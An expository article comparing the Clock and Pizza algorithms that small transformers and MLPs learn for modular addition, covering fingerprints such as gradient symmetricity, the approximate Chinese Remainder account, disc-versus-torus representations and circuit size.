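sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every term multiplies a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. A transformer's attention can do this because it multiplies activity by weights that themselves depend on the input. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit:

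Q_Clock = cos w(a + b − c)

This is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.

The Pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply the inputs. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the point halfway between them:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the center, so the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza. But the line is at only half the required angle, and the midpoint can be on either side of the center. Absolute values solve both problems. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every t, so it roughly doubles the angle, and it doesn't change if the midpoint moves to the opposite side. ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can easily produce absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).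 The resulting logit is

Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how a real network doubles the angle more accurately. Each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle φ, called its phase, and contributes to the outputs with a phase of about 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the integral

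∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

where φ runs over a full circle. In the network they studied most closely, the error of this approximation was 3% to 5%.

### Pairs that get weak answers

The Pizza logit has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. For n = 59 and frequency 1, the factor is |cos(π(a − b)/59)|. The table also shows how much the correct answer's logit exceeds that of the closest wrong answer.

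| Distance between a and b | Pizza factor | Lead in Pizza | Lead in Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.0049 | 0.0057 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.0027 | 0.0057 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.00015 | 0.0057 |

Two numbers that are 29 apart lie on almost opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is very close to the center, where all the slices meet. A network using the Pizza algorithm should therefore have more difficulty adding such pairs than others, whereas a network using the Clock formula should not.

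A network can compensate for a weak signal on one circle by using others. One of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For inputs 29 apart, the factors on these circles are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so the first and third still give a usable signal.

To see each circle's contribution, Zhong and colleagues removed the other circles from the embeddings. With one circle left, the Pizza network's overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular distances between a and b. With three circles left, its accuracy was 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance, and with three circles it was 100%. This is good evidence that the two networks differed, because the errors followed the predicted pattern when the researchers changed the networks.

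### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues also proposed two fingerprints for sorting large numbers of trained networks automatically.

Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. For an answer c, one gradient describes how its logit changes with the embedding of a, and another describes how it changes with the embedding of b. The fingerprint is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients over a set S of triples (a, b, c):

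s = (1/|S|) Σ sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are equal and s is 1. For the Clock formula, the similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance measures whether the distance between a and b determines how strong the correct answer is. Let L be the logit of the correct answer. Then

q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L among pairs with b − a = d) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs)

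If the distance determines L completely, as in the Pizza formula, L does not vary among pairs with the same distance, so q is 0. If the distance is irrelevant, q is close to 1.

The two networks that Zhong and colleagues studied in most detail had very different values. The Pizza network had constant attention, which weights both inputs equally, while the Clock network had ordinary trainable attention.

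| | Constant attention | Trainable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The value of 0.33 is well above the zero that the Clock formula gives, which could mean that the network partly adds its embeddings as vectors. But this is only weak evidence, because gradients also depend on what the network does with embeddings just off the circle, which the formula doesn't describe.

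### How attention and width change the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks between these two designs. They replaced the attention matrix M by

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. Attention is constant when α = 0 and ordinary when α = 1. In one-layer transformers of width 128, they saw a clear change from Pizza to Clock as α increased. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to switch. Their explanation is that the linear layers gain more from extra width than attention does, which favors vector addition. After several tries, they also found a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that met their definition of Pizza (s = 0.995 and q = 0.156).

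All the networks in these comparisons answered every held-out question correctly, so the change didn't show in their accuracy. But the comparisons left out most of the trained networks. They included only networks whose embeddings formed clear circles, which were 34% of the fully accurate one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

Stopping training early could also lead to the wrong conclusion. In one network with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern that gradually disappeared as training continued.

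### The approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition and seven meet the second, but only 10 meets both.

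This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. But a neuron can still narrow down the candidates approximately. A neuron of frequency 17 that peaks at 0 has the value cos(2π · 17a/59) for input a. This is 0.99 at 7 and 52, 0.98 at 14 and 45, and positive for 29 of the 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. A true coset contains all the numbers with the same remainder. Neurons with other phases and frequencies have high values on other sets, and when the network adds up their contributions, the correct answer gets the highest total.

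They also prove that a network needs only a few frequencies. Suppose the logits are sums of cosines with m randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eight when n = 5,900. In experiments with networks of both kinds, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, and *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports nearly identical constants for the two designs.

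This account describes what the networks have in common but doesn't show that their internal steps are the same. The logits in the theorem have no factor that depends on a − b, so the description leaves out what distinguishes Pizza from Clock. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits could carry out the procedure. They compare the procedure to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

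### A disc and a torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks with constant and trainable attention use equivalent representations as well as the same abstract procedure. They group the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and study the activity of each group as a whole before the ReLU.

Their theorem assumes "simple neurons", whose activity before the ReLU is

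N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

where φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. It also assumes that the two phases have the same distribution and that this distribution is spread over a range of values instead of a few isolated points. There are then two possible results, each with probability 1:

- If φ_L = φ_R in every neuron, the group's activity has two dimensions and forms a disc, with coordinates (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb). This is the vector addition of the Pizza algorithm.
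- Otherwise, the activity has four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb). (This needs at least four neurons.)

The disc follows from a standard identity. If both phases are φ, then

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

so every neuron in the group is a weighted sum of the same two quantities.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons, and the activity formed the same kind of disc. The Clock network was apparently adding vectors too. A network that adds the two embeddings before its first layer also produced a disc. In a network that concatenates them (joins them end to end), four components each explained about 25% of the variance,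 and the activity formed a torus.

If a neuron's two phases differ by an angle g, the disc's dimensions contain cos²(g/2) of the neuron's variance. A share above 99% therefore means that g is typically below about 11 degrees, or two positions on a circle of 59. If the two phases are unrelated, the share averages one half, so we'd expect four equal components from the concatenating network. Under the theorem, even slightly unequal phases give a torus, but a very thin torus is hard to tell from a disc in practice.

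### Holes as a fingerprint

To compare shapes in many networks, the team used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, its loops and the empty spaces it encloses:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Enclosed spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The activity for all 3,481 inputs is a cloud of separate points, which has no holes in the strict sense. The team therefore used persistent homology, which involves joining points closer than some distance, gradually increasing that distance and looking for holes that last over a wide range. They trained each design from 100 random seeds with one, two and three layers. First-layer activity was mostly a disc in the adding networks and both kinds of attention network, and a torus in the concatenating ones. Activity in later layers tended towards a circle, the natural shape for the answers.

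This fingerprint doesn't depend on matching neurons between networks, and stretching the activity doesn't change it. But it can miss small holes. The method sometimes classified the final outputs as a disc, though in the cases the team checked by hand, the shape was a ring with a small hole. It could also miss the holes of a thin torus.

The team also recorded which inputs activated each neuron most strongly in 703 one-layer networks of each design. They compared the resulting distributions using a statistical distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.03 between the two kinds of attention network, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the concatenating networks. The difference between the two kinds of attention network was small, but larger than chance would explain.

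### How strong is the case for one algorithm?

There is strong evidence that both attention designs mainly add vectors in the first layer, but it is less clear that the Clock network does nothing else. The theorem rules out the Clock representation only because it assumes simple neurons, which add a term for a to a term for b and never multiply them. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in the trainable-attention networks also had a term that depends on the sum of the angles, as the Clock algorithm requires, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication.

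The result of the test with a single circle is also hard to explain if the Clock network uses only a disc. In a disc, pairs of inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle have almost the same representation, so accuracy should fall for those pairs, as it did in the Pizza network. But the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on distance. Perhaps the last 1% of the variance, or the neurons with the extra term, distinguishes these pairs. A component with little variance can still be essential, as the experiments with easy and hard features showed. One could test this by removing everything outside the disc from the Clock network, leaving one circle, and checking whether accuracy falls for distant pairs.

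However, McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons in transformers with fitted waves, and in many training settings this did not reduce accuracy. A product of the two inputs therefore doesn't seem necessary in that layer. But their definition of a simple neuron allows different phases for the two inputs, so the replacement could preserve a thin torus. These networks also still had all their circles.

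*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives some support to the idea that one description fits both algorithms. In a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 15, each neuron's output phase was the sum of its two input phases. If both input phases are φ, the output phase is 2φ, which is the doubling that Yip and colleagues found in Pizza networks. The same rule could therefore apply to neurons in both disc and torus networks.

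### What the original fingerprints measured

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also calculated the two original fingerprints for their own networks, using all 59³ triples instead of a random sample of 100. The adding and concatenating networks had values at nearly opposite extremes, with the attention networks in between. The team concluded that the fingerprints mainly detect whether neurons have different phases for the two inputs.

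Neither fingerprint could classify every attention network correctly, but gradient symmetricity separated the two groups quite well. The statistical distance between them was 0.78 on that metric, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. The paper's summary that the two designs are "very close to each other under all metrics" therefore overstates their similarity. Gradient symmetricity may respond to the small departures from the disc that have little effect on the analysis of variance.

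Distance irrelevance, q, is undefined for an ideal Clock network, because the correct answer's logit is the same for every pair and both standard deviations are zero. The high values in real Clock networks come from variation that the formula doesn't predict. The score also shows only whether the logit's variation follows the distance between inputs, not how large the variation is. A network whose weak pairs are only slightly weaker than the rest can have the same q as one that nearly fails on its weak pairs.

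A Pizza network's outputs can also look more like a Clock's. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to a constant-attention network and found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Most neurons had a weaker second frequency, twice their main one. The second frequency adds a term proportional to −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c), which strengthens the correct answer for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza factor is close to zero. When they considered only the part of the output that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

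Explained variance is a poor way to separate the two formulas because their outputs are so similar. The average of |cos x| is 2/π and the average of its square is ½, so the Clock formula explains (2/π)² / ½, or 81%, of the variance in a perfect Pizza output. Zhong and colleagues found a clear difference when they isolated single circles, where the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 75%. A fingerprint can therefore give a different result for one part of a network than for the whole.

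### "Same algorithm" at different levels

Whether two of these networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description | Constant and trainable attention | Attention and concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | Same | Same |
| Combining a few frequencies | Same | Same |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Nearly the same disc | Disc and torus |
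| Response to small changes in the embeddings | Usually different, with some overlap | Very different |

Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by a pattern in the outputs rather than by a particular circuit. They proved that any symmetric weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so many different circuits would produce this pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues instead base their description on the shape of the activity in the first layer.

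Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc and the torus as versions of the same solution because adding coordinates turns the torus into the disc:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄)

But no map can turn the disc back into the torus. The pairs (3, 8) and (8, 3) have the same position on the disc and different positions on the torus. The team suggests that all the networks approximate a map from the torus to the circle,

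(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

which is exactly the angle addition of the Clock algorithm. Their common solution therefore has a Clock as its overall function, with a Pizza as one way to carry it out.

For many purposes, the disc and the torus should count as different mechanisms because they fail differently. On the disc, at frequency 1, the sum of two embeddings has length 2 when a = b but only 0.05 when the inputs are 29 apart. On the torus, the length is always 1.41. Noise of size 0.01 in each coordinate would therefore scramble the distant pairs on the disc but hardly affect any pair on the torus. Someone who wants to know how a network adds numbers in general can treat the two as one algorithm, but predicting its errors under noise requires the more detailed description.

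### The same algorithm with more or fewer neurons

Networks can also carry out the same algorithm with different numbers of neurons. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, call the procedure the algorithm and its arrangement across neurons the circuit. They trained networks on addition modulo 31, either normally with the Adam optimizer or after rescaling the gradients so that every first-layer neuron received an equally strong learning signal. They estimated the number of neurons in use from the sizes aⱼ of the neurons' outgoing weights:

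effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

Networks trained normally used about 154 of their 256 neurons, and those trained with equal signals used about 254. Several checks indicated that both used the same algorithm. One of these, distance irrelevance, gave values between 0.976 and 0.990, which appear to rule out the Pizza pattern. These values don't show that the networks multiply their inputs as a Clock would, because the networks receive concatenated inputs, and Zhong and colleagues had also found very high values in networks of that kind.

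CKA would not have revealed the difference in circuit size. The score between the two kinds of network was 0.69, compared with 0.57 between normally trained networks with different seeds and 0.74 between networks trained with equal signals.

Longer training didn't remove the difference either. After 200,000 passes through the data, ten times the usual number, the normal networks still used about 60% of their neurons and the others used 99%. A normal network used nearly all of its neurons early on, when it had memorized the training pairs but couldn't yet answer new ones. By the time it could, the share had fallen to between 59% and 67%. A difference in training speed can't explain the result, because a normal network never combined high test accuracy with nearly full use of its neurons.

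The networks trained with equal signals had slightly lower test accuracy, 97.6% compared with 99.8%. But when Sager and colleagues switched fully trained normal networks to equal signals, the share of neurons in use rose from 61% to 99% and test accuracy was 99.7%, the same as in networks that continued normal training. Networks that used more of their neurons withstood random deletions better, but those with smaller circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly idle.
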